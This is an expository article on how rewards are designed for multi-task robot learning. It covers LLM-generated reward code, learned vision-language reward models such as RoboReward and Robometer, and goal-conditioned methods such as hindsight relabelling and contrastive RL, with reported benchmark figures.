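Eureka and the later reward searches described below train a separate policy for each task, so they don't address how to make rewards work together across tasks. In a published example for a running humanoid, GPT-4 wrote a reward that included an exponential of the robot's speed, and this term grew from about 1 to more than 200 during training. In a multi-task average, such a reward would dominate Meta-World's rewards, which range from 0 to 10. Rescaling it would be easy, but a search that scores each task separately does not select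 for comparable scales.

### Rewards that read the simulator's state

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave people more of the work. An expert described the environment as a compact set of Python classes, and GPT-4 used them to write a dense reward. A user could then watch a video of the trained policy and ask for changes in plain language. Without this feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

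*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) restricts the language model further. The model fills in a template describing the desired motion, then sets the targets and weights of reward terms that people have already written. A planner finds actions that maximise the reward in real time, so there is no policy to train. The system handled about 90% of 17 simulated tasks, but each type of robot needs its own template.

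All three systems write rewards that depend on privileged state. Eureka's instructions allow only variables of the simulated environment as inputs, and Xie and colleagues say that their reward code "does not need to handle perception". Writing rewards automatically therefore makes them easier to produce but no easier to observe on a real robot.

The usual reply is to train in simulation and transfer the finished policy. Xie and colleagues did this with a real arm that picked up and stacked cubes. Their policy still needed the cubes' positions, which they estimated with an image-segmentation model and a depth camera. Language to Rewards also ran on a real arm, using a printed marker to locate the table and an object detector. It added a reward term for steady movement because the planner produced motions the hardware couldn't perform.

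This reply works where a good simulation exists. A model could write a reward in seconds for covering a bowl with a cloth, but only after someone has built a simulated cloth that behaves enough like a real one. Another approach is to have a model judge camera images directly, which doesn't require the simulator's variables.

### The number of training runs

At 400 training runs per task, Eureka would need 20,000 runs for 50 tasks. The rough calculation for hand-written Meta-World rewards assumed five runs per task, or 250 in all. Ma and colleagues report that one pass through the search took less than a day on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors, so five passes for each of 50 tasks would take up to 250 days on one such machine. This is a lot of computing, but it needs little human attention and can be spread over many machines. Automatic search also makes it easier to change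 the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that experts often fit a reward to one algorithm, and an automatic search probably does the same, but it can be rerun for a new algorithm without anyone redoing the work by hand.

Later researchers have mostly tried to get more out of each run. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, noticed that Eureka shows the model only the best reward from the previous round, so the model can keep repeating a mediocre idea. They added a table that records, across the whole search, how many rewards have used each state variable and how much success those rewards had. If a reward uses four variables and its policy succeeds 80% of the time, each variable gets a credit of 0.2. The instructions encourage the model to try variables with high credit and few uses.

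In Heng and colleagues' search, the model chooses which variables to read in odd-numbered rounds. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps those variables and changes the formula, provided the success rate is high enough. With the same number of candidates per search as Eureka, they did better on 9 of the 20 two-handed tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. They attribute the six worse results to success thresholds that were too high. With a lower threshold, they beat Eureka on the two of these tasks they retested, by 0.54 to 0.50 and 1.00 to 0.96, but they chose that threshold after seeing the first results.

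Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, replaced Eureka's round-by-round search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree holds a reward program, the reasoning behind it, and the results of training on it. The search picks a node to develop by weighing its score against how rarely it has been tried. Early rewards for a hard task often all score near zero, so the choice also uses the model's own estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. The model then makes one of five kinds of change:

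- add or remove terms
- adjust the weights
- borrow terms from the best programs elsewhere in the tree
- continue the line of reasoning that led to this node
- write something deliberately different

Gao and colleagues compared this with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, allowing each method 80 candidates per task. They scaled the scores so that training on the success metric gives 0 and training on the expert reward gives 1. The first two rows below are their averages. The last two are averages without the cabinet-opening task, calculated from their per-task scores.

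| Average scaled score | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, all seven tasks | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| RF-Agent, all seven tasks | 1.70 | 2.68 |
| Eureka, without the cabinet | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, without the cabinet | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task has a large effect because its expert reward is poor. The expert reward scored 0.11 and the success metric alone scored 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 with GPT-4o becomes 10.7 on the new scale, which accounts for more than half of its average of 2.68. Without that task, RF-Agent's lead is large with the weaker model and fairly small with the stronger one. RF-Agent with the weaker model does about as well as Eureka with the stronger one, which suggests that a better model can partly replace a better search. Both models are now well behind the best available, so a current model might need far fewer candidates.

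A better search can also make harder tasks possible. With the weaker model, Eureka reached less than half the expert reward's success rate on some two-handed tasks, such as stacking blocks, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the expert reward. But each method had 512 candidates per task, more than the 400 in the original Eureka experiments, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent still needs repeated training runs.

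### One attempt, built from subtasks

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drops the search. In a single exchange, the language model splits a task into subtasks such as "move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal". It also writes one function that works out the current subtask from the state, and another that measures progress. A robot halfway through the third subtask has a progress of 2.5. The reward uses progress as the potential in the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues, and adds a bonus for success.

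The policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask's name. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five runs per task, and report that their method learned faster and succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with on nearly every task. It succeeded almost every time when the robot had to pick an object out of a hole or set a peg upright, while the other methods stayed below 15%.

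The printed reward code for Meta-World's pick-and-place task has several mistakes. To measure progress on "move to goal", it should divide the object's remaining distance by its starting distance from the goal, but it divides by the distance the object has moved. When the robot has lifted the object 1 cm and has 25 cm to go, progress falls from above zero to 2 + (1 − 25/1) = −22. Progress also drops from nearly 3 to 1 when the task is complete.

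If training used this code as printed, the potential-based form would have limited the damage. The agent loses reward for the sudden drop when it lifts the object but regains it as it approaches the goal. Without that form, the same code would give a robot up to nearly 3 per step for holding the object just short of the goal, and only 1 per step for finishing. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they used progress directly as the reward. The success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. Ng and colleagues' theorem is therefore especially useful for rewards that nobody has checked line by line.

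Zhang and colleagues also tested trained policies on Meta-World tasks they hadn't practised. A policy trained to open a faucet had to close a drawer or press a button, and one trained on pick-and-place had to press a handle or sweep a puck into a hole. Every method did worse on the new tasks, but the performance of Zhang and colleagues' method dropped the least. Its drop was much larger when the policy didn't receive the subtask names. This is evidence that descriptions like "move to object" help a policy carry skills across tasks. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can write good rewards for new tasks, because the policies received no further training.

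Some researchers avoid training runs by not using rewards. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt, using images of what went wrong. This method reached 100% success on two simulated tasks and 91% on a third.

### Someone still has to define success

Every search described so far needs a success metric to pick the best reward. Ma and colleagues define the problem as finding the reward whose trained policy scores highest on a given metric. Zhang and colleagues don't search, but they state in their prompt that the object must end up within 7 cm of the target. The language model therefore saves people from writing the dense reward, but they still have to say what counts as success.

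For many tasks, writing a metric is much less work than writing a reward, because a metric doesn't have to guide learning and nobody has to balance its terms. The metric for putting a block in a bucket is one line of code that checks whether the block is within 0.2 of the bucket. But the search for a reward can only be as good as the metric. For the running humanoid, the metric was forward speed. Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which a person described what was wrong with the robot's gait, and the model revised the reward from those comments. The resulting robot ran slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people who saw videos of both gaits preferred it.

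Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, looked at behaviours that are easier to recognise than to measure. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot might drag itself along with its front legs and still earn a high reward for moving forward. In their system, a model interprets video of each trained policy from several angles and describes how the behaviour differs from the request. The system stores the rewards, policies and descriptions in a tree, and language models use this history to decide which reward to revise and how. Finally, the system picks the policy whose description best fits the request, so it needs no success metric.

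Across seven walking, running and hopping tasks, three other video models gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best competing method. People who compared videos of three of the behaviours preferred ROOT's 51% to 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage. Simulator measurements were also less favourable for some gaits. In a sideways crab crawl, ROOT's foot contacts matched the target pattern 48% of the time, compared with 65% for Text2Reward's.

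The video models made some serious errors. They rated a competing method 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, even though it scored 0% in the simulator, where the score combines staying upright, speed, coordination and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. This problem also affects the search, because a similar model chooses the winner.

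Even so, the history of earlier attempts and the feedback from videos of the policies seem to help. On three of the tasks, the full system's average simulator score was 51%, compared with 11% without the history and 2% without either. These averages appear to come from one search per task and version, so luck may account for some of the difference. A trotting policy from ROOT also worked on a real four-legged robot, where its steps were more regular than those of the manufacturer's controller.

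The other option is to have a language model write the success test too. When a task has no test, Heng and colleagues give the model the task's description, along with the description and success test of another task in the same environment, and have it write one. They say the results can reach expert level, but their main comparison uses benchmark tasks that already had tests. If this works reliably, a person would need to write only one test per environment, and a model could invent new tasks and their tests together.

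Whether that settles the objection depends on what the tasks are for. Suppose a model invents the task "open the drawer" and writes a test that passes once the drawer has moved 1 cm. The search will find a reward that produces a policy that moves the drawer 1 cm and scores highly on the test. If the aim is to give a meta-learning agent varied practice, this does little harm, because moving a drawer 1 cm is still a well-defined task. If the aim is to open the drawer, the test is wrong, and more searching against it won't reveal the mistake. A person could catch it by reading one line of code or watching one video, which is far less work than writing a dense reward but still has to be done for each task.

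## The case for one learned judge that scores every task

When a language model writes the reward, people still have to define success, and they need a simulator whose variables the reward code can read. A third view is that researchers should train a single general reward model. It takes a video of the robot and an instruction in plain words, and returns a score:

reward = F(video, instruction)

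The same judge, F, scores every task, so specifying a new task takes one sentence, whereas MT-Opt's success detector needed new videos and labels for each new task.

If such a model works, it meets both requirements for a reward. The reward is observable outside a simulator because the model reads camera images, and it is easier to learn from because the model scores partial progress. Most of these models also score every task on one scale, which would remove the need to adjust the tasks' reward functions by hand to match each other. The model can also score an old video against a new instruction without anyone labelling it, which makes recorded episodes easier to reuse.

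The case for one learned judge depends on the model giving sensible scores for tasks, objects and robots that were not in its training data. Most of the research is about which data and labels make that possible.

### From matching pictures to learning from robots

The first versions used no robot data. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector), and the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this directly as a reward. If x is the vector for the current image and y is the vector for the instruction, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

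reward = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

This was enough to train a simulated humanoid on most of the tasks the researchers tried, with little or no tuning of the wording. Larger CLIP models gave significantly better rewards.

Part of the similarity is unrelated to the goal, since any picture of a humanoid fits a sentence about a humanoid to some extent. The researchers reduced this effect by using a second, baseline text to remove irrelevant dimensions from the comparison. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes RoboCLIP, a related method that compares the text with a video of the whole episode and gives one reward at the end.

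Similarity scores suit a task like kneeling, which is visible in the whole picture. They suit manipulation less well, because success may depend on a few centimetres in one corner of the image. Liang, Lin and colleagues note in their survey that a similarity score for the whole image can average out such small changes.

Later researchers therefore trained reward models on recordings of robots. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a small set of demonstrations with instructions. They trained a model to predict how far each demonstration had progressed, so the correct answer at frame t of a video with T frames is t/T. They then used the model's scores to train a policy, both on the same demonstrations and through practice on variations of the tasks that no one had demonstrated.

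A model trained only on successful demonstrations could learn that progress always rises. To prevent this, Zhang, Luo and colleagues added videos that run forward and then backward. If a 100-frame video plays to frame 60 and then rewinds to frame 40, the correct progress score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. They report that their method learned new tasks twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved a real two-armed robot's pre-trained policies fivefold.

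Rewinding videos is an easy way to create examples of failure, but they are not very realistic. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as dropping an object, unfolds forward in time. A falling cup looks different from a reversed video of someone lifting one.

### RoboReward

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward mainly from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. The demonstrations are all successes, because people recorded them to teach robots what to do. A reward model trained only on successes can fit the data perfectly by giving every video the top score, without using the video or the instruction.

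Lee and colleagues turned these successes into failures in two ways. One was to keep the video and change the instruction. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, described the video in detail. Language models then proposed other instructions for which the same video would be a failure or a partial success, and a final check discarded proposals that didn't fit. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove might earn partial credit if the new instruction were to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but no credit if the instruction were to clean the pot. MT-Opt had done roughly the opposite by reusing failures at one task as successes at another.

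The other way was to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A video that stops halfway usually shows a partly finished task.

Each episode gets a score from 1 to 5 for the state in which it ends:

| Score | Rubric | Invented example for "put the pepper in the pot" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The pepper hasn't moved |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The gripper has pushed the pepper slightly towards the pot |
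| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The pepper is on the stove beside the pot |
| 4 | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet | The pepper is in the pot, but its stem sticks out over the rim |
| 5 | Every requirement met | The pepper is in the pot |

Lee and colleagues chose a five-level progress scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to predict only success or failure, one to predict progress as a continuous number, and one to predict progress in five levels. Policies learned much more slowly from the success-or-failure model than from the other two, which did about equally well. People also find it easier to assign one of five levels consistently than a continuous number.

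The collection also includes RoboArena, a set of robot policy attempts that people had already scored. It includes natural failures, but on only one type of robot. The complete training set has 45,072 episode-score pairs. Lee and colleagues used it to train the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other episodes, whose scores people had checked. No task description appeared in both training and test. They measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better.

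| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the robot training | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the weakest of the 22 | 1.607 |

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The best models did clearly better but were still off by about two thirds of a level on average. RoboReward 8B only narrowly beat GPT-5 mini, and the general-purpose models in the comparison are now well behind the best available. Results also varied a lot between data sources, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on one set of recordings from a two-armed robot.

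The artificial failures were essential. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the clipped videos, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.075. When they also left out the changed instructions, it rose to 1.450, worse than always answering 3 would be under the assumption above. On the RoboArena episodes alone, all three versions did about equally well. Training on natural failures from one type of robot therefore enabled the model to score that robot, but not others.

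Lee and colleagues also used the 8B model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the model. They started with a policy that rarely succeeded and gave it 6,000 steps of practice, or about 90 full-length episodes. They repeated the training with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, and with scores from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure.

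| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the person's reward led to 15 successes and RoboReward's to 10, a gap that could be partly luck. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is larger, at 10 successes to 2 on the monkey task and 16 to 9 on the drawer. This is good evidence that a general reward model can train a real robot on a task it has never seen, at least when the task is short and the policy already succeeds occasionally.

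### Robometer

RoboReward gives one score per episode, so the robot gets no information about which part of an attempt went well. A model that predicts progress at every frame would provide a dense reward, but failed attempts are hard to label for training. In a successful demonstration, t/T is a reasonable label for frame t of T. When the robot grasps a cup, drops it and knocks it over, no frame has an obvious label, and labelling by hand is expensive. Robots produce many failed attempts, and models trained only on progress labels can't use most of them.

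Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, got around this with comparisons. It may be hard to say whether a failed attempt was 30% or 50% complete, but it is easy to say that a successful one was better. Their model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts which video carries out the instruction better, and for each frame of the first video it also predicts the progress so far and whether the task is done. Training minimises the sum of three losses, each of which is a penalty for wrong predictions:

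L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss uses q, the model's probability that the first video is better:

L_pref = −log q if the first video is better, and −log(1 − q) if the second is

If the model gives the first video a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when that is right and 2.3 when it is wrong.

The progress loss applies to each frame t of the T frames:

L_prog = (1/T) × sum over t of CE(target for t/T, prediction at t)

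The model predicts progress as a probability distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy, CE, measures how far this distribution is from the target. A target that falls between two bin centres is split between those bins, so at frame 4 of 8 the two middle bins get half each. When the model is in use, its progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities.

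The success loss compares cₜ, the predicted probability that the task is done at frame t, with sₜ, which is 1 at the last frame of a successful video and 0 before it:

L_succ = −(1/T) × sum over t of wₜ[sₜ log cₜ + (1 − sₜ) log(1 − cₜ)]

The weights wₜ compensate for the small number of frames that show a finished task. Some operators kept recording after the robot finished, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source to find where the task ended.

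The pairs of videos come from three sources, none of which needs new human labels:

- Two attempts at the same instruction, one better than the other. A failed attempt needs no progress label here.
- Two videos with different instructions. The model receives one of the instructions, and the video that belongs to the other gets a progress of 0 throughout.
- A demonstration and a rewound version of it. The researchers pick a stretch of the video and play it forward for the better example. For the worse one, they play it forward and then partly back, or entirely backward, and the progress targets fall as the video rewinds.

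The training data contains more than a million recordings, or trajectories, from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. To test the model, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions. They measured how well the models ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order, −1 when every pair is reversed and about 0 for random scores. RoboReward's two versions scored 0.50 and 0.47.

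| Training of Robometer | Kendall's τ on new trajectories | Correlation of predicted progress with time, in successful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

A model trained only on progress tracks a successful video almost perfectly, but it is poor at telling success from failure. Training on comparisons and failed attempts as well fixes much of this weakness and hardly changes how closely the model tracks progress. Robometer also reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage comes partly from the method and partly from having more data.

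For the main test on a real arm, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues started from π₀, a general robot policy, and let it practise for 10,000 steps, or up to 45 minutes. The reward model supplied the reward and determined when the task was done, so people only had to reset the scene.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

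RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, though, because it was designed to score finished episodes and here it also had to decide when to end them.

Robometer also helped when the robot didn't practise. In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, its rewards led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative on two tasks. In another test, researchers used it to search unlabelled recordings for segments that matched an instruction. Policies trained on those segments succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on segments from the best competing method. Robometer was also somewhat better than RoboReward at detecting failures, with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed failures and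 false alarms) of 0.81 against 0.74.

### Time, success probability and touch

Later researchers have questioned whether progress is the right thing to predict. A progress value of 0.5 could mean that five seconds remain or five minutes. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the number of seconds until the task is complete. The label for a frame at time t is max(0, t_G − t), where t_G is the completion time, so the recordings' timestamps provide nearly all the labels. This made it practical to train on more than 7,000 hours of data, divided into about 3 million clips.

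Huang, Zhang and colleagues turn the prediction v into a reward by using −v as the potential in the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the drop in predicted time. If the predicted time falls from 12 seconds to 9, the robot receives a reward of 3, and if it rises back to 12, the robot receives −3.

The main difficulty was that the model could predict the time remaining without using the content of the images. If frames always arrive in order and at equal intervals, the time remaining falls by the same amount from each frame to the next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled frames at irregular times and often shuffled them during training. On trajectories the Robometer team recorded, RynnValue reached a Kendall's τ of 0.704, compared with about 0.65 for Robometer. RynnValue reached only 0.159 without the shuffling and 0.207 with evenly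 spaced frames.

A real two-armed robot trained with RynnValue's rewards on four tasks succeeded 72.5% of the time when it learned by practising and 82.5% when it learned from recordings. The strongest alternatives reached 52.5% and 63.8%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that adding episodes of the same tasks to RynnValue's training data soon stopped improving its predictions on unseen tasks, while adding new tasks kept improving them. This supports using one model for every task, because it suggests that what the model learns about one task helps it score others.

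All of these models learn mainly from demonstrations, but a robot in training mostly produces clumsy attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a model called eVTA₀ only on a policy's own attempts and on whether each one succeeded. It predicts the probability of eventual success, given what has happened so far:

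pₜ = P(success | observations up to step t)

This probability's expected value at the next step equals its value now. Suppose a robot is about to try a grasp that is equally likely to be firm or loose. If the robot goes on to succeed 80% of the time after a firm grasp and 20% after a loose one, its chance of success before the grasp is 50%. The training target at every step but the last is therefore the model's own prediction one step later. At the last step, the target is the actual result, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the target, and information about the result gradually spreads back to earlier steps.

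Wu, Wang and colleagues use p − 1 as the reward instead of p. With p, a robot could earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing, as it could with the cube reward when success ends the episode. With p − 1, hovering at p = 0.9 for 30 steps gives a total reward of −3, while finishing at once gives a total close to 0.

On four groups of simulated tasks, this reward raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On real robots, success rose by 20 to 26 points when the researchers kept updating the reward model with the policy's latest attempts, 8 to 12 points more than with a fixed reward model. The reward model needs no demonstrations, but someone or something still has to report whether each attempt succeeded.

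Robometer also can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until their effects become visible on camera, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) apply ReWiND's method to touch sensors on a gripper's two fingers, which measure how the surface deforms. When a robot assembled gears, the reward from a model that used video rose quickly and then levelled off once the gripper reached the part, while the reward from a model that used touch kept rising until the task was done.

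Adding the touch reward to a basic reward raised the success rate from 34% to 56% for threading a nut in simulation, and from 37% to 97% for picking up a real cube. A model trained on placing a box also helped with placing a can. But Wu, Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their main tasks, with 1,000 recordings per task in simulation and 80 on the real robot. It is an open question whether one model could combine touch and vision across many tasks.

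### Five questions a reward model can answer

Researchers call all of these outputs rewards, but they measure different things. In their November 2026 survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues sort reward models into five families by the question each one answers:

| Family | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward's grade for a finished episode |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ReWiND's share of the task completed |
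| Relative | Which is better? | Robometer's preference, if used alone |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | RynnValue's seconds to completion |
| Hybrid | A mixture of these | Robometer as a whole |

The outputs aren't interchangeable, partly because each needs a different conversion before an agent can maximise its sum. RynnValue's raw output is highest when the robot is furthest from finishing, so an agent that maximised it would avoid the goal. With raw progress, as with raw success probability, a robot can collect reward by hovering near the goal instead of finishing. Rewarding changes in progress avoids this, but that conversion would make no sense for an outcome grade that exists only at the end of an episode.

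Preferences leave even more undetermined. A common method gives each video a utility u and sets the probability that video a is better than video b to

P(a better than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

The predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change them. But if an agent receives u at every step and success ends the episode, adding 10 gives it an incentive to delay finishing. Two models that make the same predictions for every comparison can therefore train opposite behaviour.

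The same event can also affect the outputs differently. Suppose a robot drops a cup that lands upright within easy reach. Progress should fall, and the time to completion should rise by a few seconds. The probability of success hardly changes if the policy is good at picking things up again, but otherwise it drops sharply. Because this probability depends on the policy as well as the scene, it can become outdated as the policy improves. That is a good reason to keep updating the model, as Wu, Wang and colleagues do.

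Measuring reward in seconds also makes reward scale a problem again in multi-task training. If the reward is the drop in predicted time remaining, a ten-minute task gives 60 times as much total reward as a ten-second one. Someone would have to rescale the rewards before averaging over tasks, whereas a progress score already runs from 0 to 1 for both.

The demands on a judge also depend on how its scores are used. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that choosing the best of several attempts requires only that the scores rank them correctly. A training reward has to stay accurate even as the policy is optimized to increase it, and independent tests suggest that models good at choosing the best attempt can be poor at scoring each step.

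In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three models from the same version of Qwen3-VL: one to recognise task completion, one to estimate progress and one to identify which of two frames is closer to the goal. To compare these kinds of output, they used each model to improve the same policy on simulated ManiSkill tasks.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
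| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison | 56.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward, using privileged state | 60.7% |

Adding the progress, completion and comparison outputs together did worse than using any one of them. One possible reason is that the comparison ranges from −1 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 1, so it can move the total by twice as much. The differences are small, at one to four points, and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the order of the three is uncertain. They differ much more in speed. A comparison took about 7 seconds, because the model wrote out its reasoning first, while a progress score took 0.36 seconds. Wu, Yuan and colleagues recommend using progress to guide learning, completion to check the result, and comparison where knowing the order of two states justifies the wait.

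## The case for learning without a reward for each task

People, language models and learned judges can all supply rewards, but they have to supply one for every task. A fourth view is that a robot can do most of its training without these rewards. It could learn to reach any state someone names, it could explore once and later work out how to maximise any reward, or it could copy people.

### Turning failures into successes

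Suppose a robot has to push a box to a spot 30 cm to its right, and it pushes the box 12 cm to the left. With a sparse reward, the robot learns nothing from this episode. But the episode is a good example of how to push a box 12 cm to the left, and hindsight relabelling uses it to train the robot on that task.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a policy that receives a goal g along with the state. The goal is a position for the object, and the reward is 0 when the object is close enough to it and −1 otherwise. The method has four steps:

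1. The robot attempts goal g, and the program stores every step.
2. The program looks up where the object ended and makes that position a new goal, g′.
3. It stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The learning algorithm trains on both copies.

For the failed push, with a 50-step episode and a tolerance of 7 cm, the two copies might look like this:

| Copy | Goal | Rewards | Total |
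|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 cm to the right | −1 at every step | −50 |
| Relabelled | 12 cm to the left | −1 for 30 steps, then 0 once the box is within 7 cm | −30 |

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box responds to them. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose. Early in training, the new goals are wherever the unskilled robot happens to push the box, and they get harder as the robot improves. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) calls this an implicit curriculum and applies the idea to meta-RL with sparse rewards.

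Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a simulated arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. The same algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. For the third task, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

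They also tried rewards based on the object's distance from the goal, but the arm failed all three tasks, even with relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way lowered its reward. These reward formulas were much simpler than Meta-World's, so the result is evidence against crude dense rewards, but not against carefully designed ones.

With relabelling, a single distance test covers every position of the object. This saves little work because moving the goal was already easy. For a drawer, someone still has to define a new kind of goal, such as how far the drawer is open, and the program has to measure it.

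The distance test also needs the object's position. To run the pick-and-place policy on a real arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to the positions, it succeeded in all 5.

### Learning which states follow from which actions

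Contrastive reinforcement learning doesn't need the distance test during training. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The score is higher when the two lists are closer together:

f(s, a, g) = −|φ(s, a) − ψ(g)|

The networks learn by solving a matching problem. Given a state and an action, they have to pick out the state that came later in the same episode, g⁺, from a set that also includes states from other episodes:

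loss = −log [exp(f(s, a, g⁺)) / sum over all candidates g of exp(f(s, a, g))]

If the true later state is at distance 1 and two others are at distances 3 and 4, the networks give the true state a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. After enough training, an action scores highly for the states it tends to lead to. To reach a goal, the policy chooses actions that score highly for that goal.

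Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that this method improves greatly with much deeper neural networks. They counted how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the robot, or the object it was moving, spent near the goal:

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm pushes an object (hard version) | 171 | 410 |
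| Arm picks objects from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Humanoid reaches a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid crosses a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The deep version beat the other tested goal-reaching methods on eight of ten tasks. It also took longer to train, for example 11 hours instead of 1.5 on the humanoid's simplest task. The extra depth mostly didn't help when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own practice. That limits the deep version's use on real robots, where practice is expensive.

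*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared goal-reaching with hand-written dense rewards on 18 tasks. Its contrastive version of PPO matched or beat ordinary PPO with dense rewards on 12 of them. But 14 of the 18 are grid worlds and games in which the agent picks from a short list of actions. On the other four, which have continuous actions like a robot's, PPO with dense rewards did better overall. The choice of contrastive algorithm may partly explain this, since an older contrastive method did better than the new one on three of those four tasks, with an average score of 0.92 against 0.81.

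Osman and colleagues also tested how much a poor choice of reward or goal hurts performance. On two of the games, they trained agents with seven sensible reward functions and with seven descriptions of the goal, some of them deliberately coarse. Performance varied far more between the best and worst rewards than between the best and worst goals. This is direct evidence that a goal is easier to get right than a reward, at least for tasks that end in an easily described state.

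### Order, care and manner

A goal state specifies the desired outcome but not how the agent should reach it. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. An agent that only maximises its chance of reaching the goal will avoid the lava if touching it ends the episode, but has no reason to avoid it otherwise.

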